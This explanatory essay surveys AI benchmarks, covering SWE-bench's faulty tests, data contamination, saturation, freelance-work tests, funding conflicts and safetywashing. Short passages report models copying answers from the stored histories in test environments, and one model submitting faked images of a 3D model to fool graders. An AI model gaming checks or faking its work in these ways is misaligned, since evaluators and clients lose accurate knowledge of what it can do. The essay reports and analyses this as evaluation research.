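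Pleasing voters can still be progress. A clear answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, and exams like MMLU didn't measure clarity. OpenRouter's customers mostly choose models near the top of the Arena. They presumably find these models useful, though some may have picked them because of their rank.

There is much less evidence that the Arena made models improve faster. Its ratings cannot show this directly, because they would look the same if every model had improved twice as much. The gap between the leader and the rest has shrunk, but this could be because other developers caught up or because users were asking questions that all good models now answer well, which would make votes closer to random. The companies at the top were also competing for customers and spending heavily on larger models, and they would have done both without the Arena. It may have helped them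 find out sooner which of their finished variants people preferred, but that is a small part of building a better model.

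## SWE-bench, a test of coding agents

SWE-bench measures whether an AI model can repair real software. The model receives an open-source project's code and a bug report or feature request, and has to change the code to pass tests it cannot see. A computer runs the tests, so the benchmark needs no voters or judges. In October 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the tasks. By 2026 the best score was 94% on a cleaned-up version from OpenAI, which had stopped reporting results on it.

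### How the tasks were built

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. Users of a project report problems there as "issues". Contributors propose fixes as "pull requests", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the code. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests with and without the fix, and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

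A model's change, called a patch, has to pass the tests that the human fix made pass. It also has to pass older tests that check whether the rest of the program still works. The score is

share resolved = tasks on which every test passes / all tasks

so a patch that passes 59 of 60 tests earns nothing. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33 of them. Much of the early difficulty lay in finding the right place. Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 2.0% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it saw. With the files the human had edited, it solved 4.8%, and with only the code around the edited lines, 5.9%.

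### From 2% to 94%

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 2.0% |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | Verified | 40–52% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Verified | 74.5% |
| February 2026 | Best published score | Verified | 80.9% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

These scores are not directly comparable. Claude 2 wrote each patch in one attempt, while later systems are agents that open files, run the code and revise their work. The tasks also changed in August 2024, when OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. To select them, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Epoch AI warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its setup in February 2026.

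Models still improved a great deal on fixed tasks. On 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR studied, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 30 passing patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about 15 months later, produced 63.

Companies soon began routinely citing Verified scores at product launches. TestingCatalog put one in a headline, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% SWE-bench score* (2025). According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI also wanted a better measure of how far models could act on their own, which was part of its framework for deciding whether a model was dangerous.

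The format also suits training. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 examples from 37 other projects and used them to teach two open models to imitate human fixes. Developers can also use examples that come with tests for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a patch that passes the tests. Any project with an issue list and good tests can supply more examples. Startups now build such exercises, called environments, and sell them to AI developers, who seldom disclose how much they train on them.

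SWE-bench may have sped up this work by showing that repairs to whole projects could be scored automatically, at a time when most coding tests required only a few self-contained lines. But developers were already selling coding assistants in 2023 and had strong reasons to improve them. No one has estimated how much later today's agents would have arrived without the benchmark.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

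In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests require a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior missing from the description. In one such case, the original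 pull request had fixed three problems, but the task described only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed at least 51 of them. The score surprised a commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, who had expected Verified to saturate well below 100% and was not sure that 93.9% was possible.

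A model can pass a flawed task by guessing correctly from the project's conventions or by having memorized the human fix. OpenAI found signs of memorization in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called edit_only. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django, a framework for building websites, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

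OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every Verified task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized material. All three reproduced parts of some fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

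This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the answers, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, but gives no figure. The evidence does not imply cheating, because the projects are public and developers train on public code. Willison counts 231 of the 500 tasks from Django alone, and training on the current version of Django exposes a model to the fixes.

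Jimenez and colleagues had looked for this problem in 2023. Claude 2 did about as well on issues from that year (4.2%) as on older ones (4.9%), but with scores so low, any effect of memorization would have been hard to detect. They also pointed out that anyone could keep adding new issues that models would not have seen, but Verified kept the same 500 tasks.

OpenAI had a commercial interest, since Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check against the public code, and its own model was among those it exposed.

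### Would maintainers accept the code?

The people who maintain a project may reject a patch that passes every test. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch.

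Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this correction, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

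Each model got a single attempt, which was a disadvantage because human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the failures. However, the maintainers were lenient about missing tests, which they would normally require. They may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted scores too low.

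METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on one point. If so many hard tasks have unfair tests, many failed patches should have been valid. Yet among 27 issues where METR's maintainers saw failed patches, they found only one case where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%, but that is still lower than OpenAI's audit would suggest. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch, which could be bad even if the tests were unfair.

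METR also checked whether the gap was growing, as it should if developers were improving test scores at the expense of everything else. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When only models that had set records were counted, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence of a widening gap is weak. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench does not score.

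### The replacements

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a test with longer tasks from the data company Scale AI. The next day, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reported that an audit of the whole set had found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

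As with Verified, the top score was higher than the share of sound tasks. But some of the faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers complained most often that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Some models had also found the answers inside the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' stored histories.

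The faults in both benchmarks come from the way programmers work. Contributors write tests to check a particular fix, often after a long discussion that the task leaves out. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation, which costs much more than collecting them from GitHub.

Developers have moved on to other tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 instead of SWE-bench. The five models it compares score between 32% and 49% on FrontierCode and between 56% and 70% on FrontierSWE, so both tests still separate them. Fable 5.2 leads on both, but Claude Opus 5.5 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and loses to it on FrontierSWE.

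### Contamination as a contest between developers

Leaks are hard to study from outside because companies keep their training data secret. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute Inria instead contaminated their own models on purpose. They trained French-English models with up to 24 billion parameters, using web pages chosen for the quality of their writing. An AI judge rated the models' text highly, but they scored lower on benchmarks than similar models.

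The team then continued training on a mixture that included the benchmarks' test sets. Scores rose to competitive levels, and the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. Scores were also competitive on benchmarks the team had left out, so the models had probably learned something about answering exam questions in general as well as particular answers. But even when test sets made up 75% of the mixture, the models were only moderately ahead of other open models.

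Contamination can also happen by accident. Developers often use a small model to grade web pages and keep the highest-graded ones for training. Godey and colleagues found that such filters tend to give leaked test questions very high grades. If a filter keeps a tenth of a collection, including every leaked question, those questions make up ten times as large a share of the training data as they did of the original collection.

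Godey and colleagues describe developers' choice as a game in which each gains by contaminating its training data more than its rivals do. The table shows one developer's payoff in a version of the game with invented numbers.

| | Rival stays clean | Rival contaminates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays clean | 5 | 2 |
| Developer contaminates | 7 | 4 |

A developer gets 2 more by contaminating, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore contaminate and get 4 each, although both would get 5 if they stayed clean. Their ranking is the same as if both had stayed clean, but both models are slightly worse. Contaminating can mean just not searching the training data for test questions, since removing them takes work and lowers the developer's score.

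The choice would reverse if the expected penalty were more than 2, for example from losing customers after an exposure like OpenAI's, or if leaked questions were useless. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a supervised exam with secret questions, in which organizers replace some of the questions each round and publish the old ones. But outsiders could not inspect questions while they were still in use. Independent critics found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its public tasks.

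### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to see which had stopped separating the leading models. They compared the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, and divided the gap by its statistical uncertainty:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

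where *n* is the number of test questions. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual standard error divides the variance by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by the square root of that number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. If the top model scores 80% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 77%, their formula gives an index of 0.94, which they class as very high saturation. The usual standard error would give 0.26, which they class as low. When they tried the usual version, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also treats the best score so far as the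 ceiling, so a benchmark on which five weak models tied at 30% would count as saturated.

It is therefore safer to rely on comparisons between benchmarks than on the total. Among benchmarks of similar age, those with larger test sets and those written by experts were less saturated. Of benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

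Hiding the test data made no visible difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether secrecy delays saturation. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anything from about 7% to 93%. Saturation is also the wrong way to judge secrecy, because a hidden test will still saturate once models can do the task. Test data is hidden so that models can't get high scores by remembering the answers.

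### Checkable work and open-ended work

SWE-bench's critics also worry that automatic scoring steers the whole field toward work a computer can check. Developers can easily train on such work and advertise the results, so other abilities might fall behind. The Remote Labor Index can be used to test this because people do the grading.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) starts from the observation that rapid progress on research benchmarks had not shown how much paid work AI could do. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which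 the AI's work is at least as good.

| Date | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise came from a better setup. For the July results, the organizers added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The agents worked on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times what the other models got. It finished only 218 of the projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

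The latest jump is harder to attribute to the setup. In Anthropic's November table, Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the freelance test, up from 17.9% for the previous model, Fable 5.1. That 23-point gain is larger than the gains on FrontierCode (17 points) and FrontierSWE (14 points). Points on different tests are not equivalent, but the freelance score should have risen much less if progress had been confined to work with automatic checks.

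Developers also could not have achieved the recent gain just by letting a program grade the practice work. 新智元 reports that when the organizers tried AI judges, the judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. However, developers now also cite the index when they launch models, so some of the recent gain may come from work aimed at the index.

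*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap is wide, with top scores of about 94% on Verified and 41% on freelance projects, but it has narrowed recently. When Opus 4.6 had 81% on Verified, the best freelance score was about 4%. That score has since risen 37 points, while the Verified score could rise by at most 19. Verified is now too close to its ceiling to show whether the ability it tests is still pulling ahead of performance on open-ended work.

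The difference in levels could also have other causes. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while a freelance project can take days and involve several kinds of files. METR's study avoids this problem by comparing test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches, and it still found a gap of 24 points. This is the best evidence here that models do better on what a computer checks than on what it leaves out. But such a gap could exist without any public benchmark. Automatic tests make training cheaper whether or not anyone publishes a score, so companies would still have found it easier to teach a model to pass tests than to write code that maintainers want to keep.

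## How benchmarks shape what researchers work on

Companies tuned their models for SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena. Benchmarks may also change which data researchers across a whole field use, which methods they study and which results they can publish. Researchers have looked for these effects by counting papers, interviewing colleagues and modeling the incentives.

### Which data sets researchers use

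In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues counted how often machine learning papers used each public data set between 2015 and 2020. They used records from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software link papers to data and results. The main count covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

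*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *n* is the number of data sets, *x*ᵢ the number of times papers used data set *i*, and *x̄* the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if papers use every data set equally and close to 1 if nearly all use the same one. To correct for small samples, the researchers multiplied it by *n*/(*n* − 1). If papers on a task use five data sets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the corrected coefficient is 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020.

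Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 over the five years, after adjusting for the size and age of each task. The rise was weaker for language tasks, and in some versions of the analysis the coefficient fell.

They describe this as concentration "on fewer and fewer datasets", but the coefficient can also rise when people create more data sets. If someone adds a sixth data set to the example and one paper uses it, the coefficient rises to 0.66, even though everyone else is working as before. So the count shows that use is very unequal, but it is weaker evidence that researchers are abandoning alternatives they once used.

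Researchers also borrow data from other tasks. In the median task, 58% of papers that used a data set used one designed for a different task. The figure was 72% in computer vision and 27% in language. Yet for most tasks, researchers had created more data sets than they had borrowed, so low use of these data sets was more of a problem than a lack of them. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers tested their models on data made for that task.

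Borrowing a data set made for another task can be sensible because readers can compare a new method with many old ones on familiar data. Some borrowers also add new labels to suit their task. But borrowing means a data set can keep influencing research long after people have moved on to problems its makers never considered.

Twelve institutions created the data sets that account for more than half of all use. Koch told AIhub, a website about AI research, that the count covered about 400 institutions. Large data sets are expensive to collect, and some require access to medical records or recordings from self-driving cars, so some inequality is unavoidable. But the creators' interests can differ from other people's. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government had entirely funded four of the eight leading data sets in face recognition, and those four accounted for a third of use. The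 creators of one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew it after a dispute over privacy. Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the critics' point that they give big technology companies a structural advantage.

The pattern looks quite different in companies' model release announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models from 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 39% in only one release. A few, such as the science exam GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

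This seems to contradict the finding of concentration, but a few popular tests and many rarely used ones would produce both results. The two studies also cover different choices. Researchers submitting a paper must satisfy reviewers, while companies can publish whichever scores they like. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a favorable story about their products. That probably explains part of the difference, but their sample also includes models that generate images, sound and video, which need different tests from chatbots.

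### Did benchmarks create a monoculture?

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks made AI research productive and later helped narrow it to one approach, building ever-larger deep learning models. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can raise yields but reduces variety.

They drew on archival documents and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. They also searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to AI, and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

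By one account, early AI had many theories and no agreed way to choose between them. Some researchers wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, others wanted ones that imitated human thinking, and a few studied networks modeled on the brain. DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, offered a way to settle such arguments. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The organizers invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical system won decisively.

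For the next 25 years, researchers used benchmarks but still worked on many kinds of methods. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks were each popular at times, and their accuracy was often similar. Reviewers also valued qualities other than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it. Tables of final accuracy later replaced most of these graphs.

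The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The number on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to career incentives. If publication depends on getting the best score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best system. Large companies had similar reasons for caution. A scientist at Apple told them that nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough, while adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

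The drawback, in their view, was that researchers did less work on models that people can explain or that need less data and electricity. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, describes a feedback loop. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which deep learning excelled. Because deep learning models are hard to understand, researchers then had to rely even more on benchmark scores to judge them.

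Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, suggests that researchers also keep working on the current best system because quick feedback attracts them to problems where the next score will arrive soon. The linguist Mark Liberman recalled that people who had resented DARPA's tests were soon testing their own systems after every change, and he described the cycle as "addictive". Campolo offers this explanation as a hypothesis, with no measurements.

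The main rival explanation is that deep learning took over because it worked better. Koch and Peterson themselves supply much of the evidence for this, reporting that other methods could not make the same use of GPUs or large data sets and that neural networks reliably improved as they got bigger. When two researchers complained in 2017 that the field had turned into alchemy, Yann LeCun replied that rejecting effective methods because nobody can explain them yet is like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

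The timing also supports this explanation. Researchers had been competing on benchmarks since the late 1980s without settling on one approach, and the field narrowed only after cheap parallel computing and large labeled data sets arrived. Benchmarks alone therefore cannot have caused the monoculture. They may still have made it more complete by giving researchers little reason to continue with methods that were less accurate but better in other ways.

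Publication counts can't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict a surge of papers on deep learning. The counts also group all deep learning together, even though a field that uses neural networks for everything can still explore very different ideas. Koch and Peterson write that neural network design saw essentially no major innovations between 2017 and 2021. But *Position* describes how researchers in 2020 took a network designed for medical images and used it to generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

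Better evidence would come from comparing communities that had the same computers and data but different publishing norms. If older methods survived longer where reviewers cared less about top scores, benchmarks probably helped push them out elsewhere. A funder could also run an experiment by exempting a random half of its grants from reporting benchmark results. Several years later, it could check whether those teams had tried a wider range of methods and whether any of the unusual ones had proved useful. Checking usefulness matters because a loss of variety could be a good thing if most of the lost ideas were bad.

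*Position* offers individual cases instead. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until the mid-2010s, partly because years of tuning had made them hard to beat on standard tests. A new approach had to match the results of that tuning before anyone would take it seriously. However, the computers of 1997 could not have trained a modern translation network, so benchmarks may have caused a much shorter delay than these dates suggest.

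The other case in *Position* is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and a reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. *Position* treats this as an example of what benchmarks miss, but the acceptance also shows that a major conference would publish a promising idea without a top benchmark score.

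### What researchers say about scores

The monoculture argument assumes that researchers need good scores to publish, and some say they do. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports how 19 people in research, policy and product development said they used benchmarks. The leader of one AI team said that an academic paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". A doctoral student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher".

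The pressure to compare new methods with the state of the art seems to vary between fields. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. All three who worked on language said reviewers expected such comparisons. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. In privacy research, for example, a mathematical guarantee can matter more than a score. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper did not use a larger model, which a university group could not afford.

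These are researchers' impressions of what reviewers want, and requiring a paper to compare its method with the best existing one is weaker than requiring it to do better. A direct test would compare papers that scored just above the previous record with papers that scored just below it. Luck decides many such small differences, so the two groups should be about equally good. If the papers just above the record were accepted, cited or funded much more often, they would be getting rewarded for the record itself. The citation figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet do not settle this, because they group papers by dataset rather than by score.

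People who build products gave scores less weight. Hardy and colleagues found that low scores were more likely to rule a model out than high scores were to get one released. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone make a critical decision, such as whether to launch a product, because of a benchmark. Another engineer compared scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for judging which of two people is healthier.

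Several of these companies had built their own tests, because public ones did not resemble what their customers did. If that is common, public benchmarks may affect research papers and advertising more than they affect finished products. The sample can't show how common it is, because the interviewers found participants through their own contacts, referrals and social media.

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight of their participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway as a rough guide, although their own tally lists only six skeptics and three people who used rankings to narrow down their choices. One participant said that a ranking "is like a prior to somehow limit my search space". Five of the eight had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards before the study, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues.

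All eight interviewees also preferred rankings based on people's votes over fixed tests. Some of them had barely heard of leaderboards and were reacting for the first time to examples the interviewer showed them, so their preference is weak evidence of how they work.

A benchmark can also push some researchers away from a popular task by making it obvious how little is left to gain. One language researcher described looking for areas where the leading models did badly or that leaderboards did not cover, because new research was easier to find there.

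### Who writes the tests and who pays for them

Benchmarks increasingly come from industry. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' sample, 44% worked in industry and 39% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49% and 33%. Company engineers know what customers want from a model, so their tests may be more realistic, but they can also choose tests on which their own models do well.

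A developer can influence a benchmark by paying for it, even if someone else writes the questions. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had agreed with Epoch AI to keep this secret until o3's release. OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train the model on the problems.

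The deal meant that outsiders had to take the score on trust, and until the release they didn't know they had a reason to doubt it. Branford and Kraft go too far when they argue that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They present no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and the mathematicians might never have written the problems without the money. A written agreement, public from the start, and a set of problems that the sponsor could not see would have removed much of the doubt with little effort.

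Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use economic theory to explain why such arrangements arise. A good benchmark helps everyone who needs to compare models, but its makers receive only part of that benefit. Suppose a test costs $3 million and is worth $10 million to all its users combined, but an independent group could recover only 20% of that value, or $2 million. The group would lose $1 million, so it would not build the test. This argument fits RTI's estimate that TREC returned more than it cost, mostly to companies that had not paid for it. A developer that expects to do well on a test has an extra reason to fund it.

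The models of competition on Chatbot Arena treated the test as fixed and let companies adjust their models. Esposito and Zhang also let a company change the test:

new weight of a question = original weight + *λ* × *ℓ* × *a*

Here *ℓ* is the company's effort to influence the designers, *λ* is how easily it can influence them, and *a* indicates whether the question favors the company. The company weighs the reward from a higher score against the effort needed to get it.

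In a hypothetical example, company A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in writing, and company B scores 60 and 90. If both subjects count equally, each company averages 75. If A persuades the designers to give mathematics 60% of the weight, A's average rises to 78 and B's falls to 72, although neither company has improved its model and every individual score is still correct. More often, a company might only suggest which subjects to include.

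The model implies that companies will try harder to influence a benchmark when more money or regulation depends on it and when its designers are easier to sway. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, so it does not show how often companies try to influence benchmarks or how much they gain.

The paper's data support a different claim, that hard questions are expensive to write. Professionals hired by a platform to train and test AI earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data come from micro1, which runs the platform and has a commercial interest in showing that such experts are scarce.

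### A simulation of hidden tests

People often propose hiding a test's questions to prevent companies from tuning their models to it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation built at Stanford University to explore what else hiding them might do. The simulation contains six AI developers, a test organizer, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funders and 51 groups of customers. Language models play the developers, regulator and funders in some runs. In others, these participants follow fixed rules, as customers always do. Each run lasts 40 rounds, with each round representing a month.

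Every simulated AI model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise, and customer satisfaction is another weighted average, based on what customers need. Developers see their scores, gradually work out which abilities the benchmarks reward, and then decide how to spend their budgets.

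Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with ones that kept both the questions and the weighting of abilities private. On most benchmarks, privacy narrowed the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark measured, but on a few it widened the gap.

In a simplified example, a model has 90 points in reasoning and 60 in communication. Its users value both equally, so their satisfaction is the average, 75.

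| Benchmark | Weight on reasoning | Weight on communication | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 80% | 20% | 84 | 9 |
| Private, closer to users' needs | 60% | 40% | 78 | 3 |
| Private, further from users' needs | 90% | 10% | 87 | 12 |

Keeping benchmark questions private makes it harder to train on them, but doesn't ensure that they test the right abilities. If the private questions give more weight to abilities that users care less about, the score becomes more misleading.

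Dave and colleagues state that their simulation only generates hypotheses. They chose users' needs by hand and built in benchmarks that, on average, overvalue reasoning and coding, which guaranteed some gap between scores and satisfaction. They also assumed that funders give more money to developers with high scores, so the simulation is not evidence that real investors do. A test of the hypothesis would follow several benchmarks as they switched from public to private questions and check whether their scores became better or worse at predicting which models satisfy users.

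### The dispute over publishing hard tests

For people who worry about the risks of AI, a benchmark that speeds up research can be a problem. If researchers publish a hard test of AI systems' ability to do AI research as a warning, they also give developers a clear target and perhaps practice material, which could speed up the progress they were worried about. SWE-bench, for instance, came with thousands of training examples.

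Safety researchers who favor publication answer that developers already measure these abilities in private. Without public tests, governments and outside researchers would know less, while developers would continue much as before. Developers also need such tests to decide when a model requires stronger safeguards.

Which side is right probably depends on the ability being tested. A public test adds little incentive where companies already have paying customers, as they did for coding assistants. It could matter more for an ability few customers ask for, because the chance of a record score might be the main reason to work on it.

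Esposito and Zhang propose that benchmark organizers keep the questions secret, publish how they wrote and checked them, and be independent of the companies they test. Outsiders would then get the results without developers getting questions to practice on. The organizers' independence is essential because hiding questions from the public achieves little if a developer has paid for them and can see them.

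Many safety benchmark scores rise with general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice critics call safetywashing. For example, a test of truthfulness might consist of questions about common misconceptions. A more capable model answers more of them correctly because it has learned more facts, even if it is just as likely to deceive people as the previous model.

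One remedy is to compare a model with others of similar capability. Suppose models that score about 80 on general tests usually score about 75 on the safety test. A new model that scores 80 and 75 is no safer than its capability would predict, while one that scores 80 and 85 may be. Users still benefit from safety gains that come from greater capability, since a model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers. But developers would have produced those gains anyway by making better models, so they are a poor measure of what safety research has added.

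*Position* raises the more basic objection that people have to agree on what counts as safe or aligned before anyone can measure it, whereas a model's ability to translate a sentence or prove a theorem does not depend on who is judging it. The paper argues that the field has not shown that benchmark scores track real progress on safety and alignment as they did on earlier questions. This is convincing for broad claims that a model is "aligned" but less so for specific behavior. Testers can check whether a model obeys an instruction to stop or refuses to help with a particular kind of attack, although they still have to decide which behaviors belong in the test.
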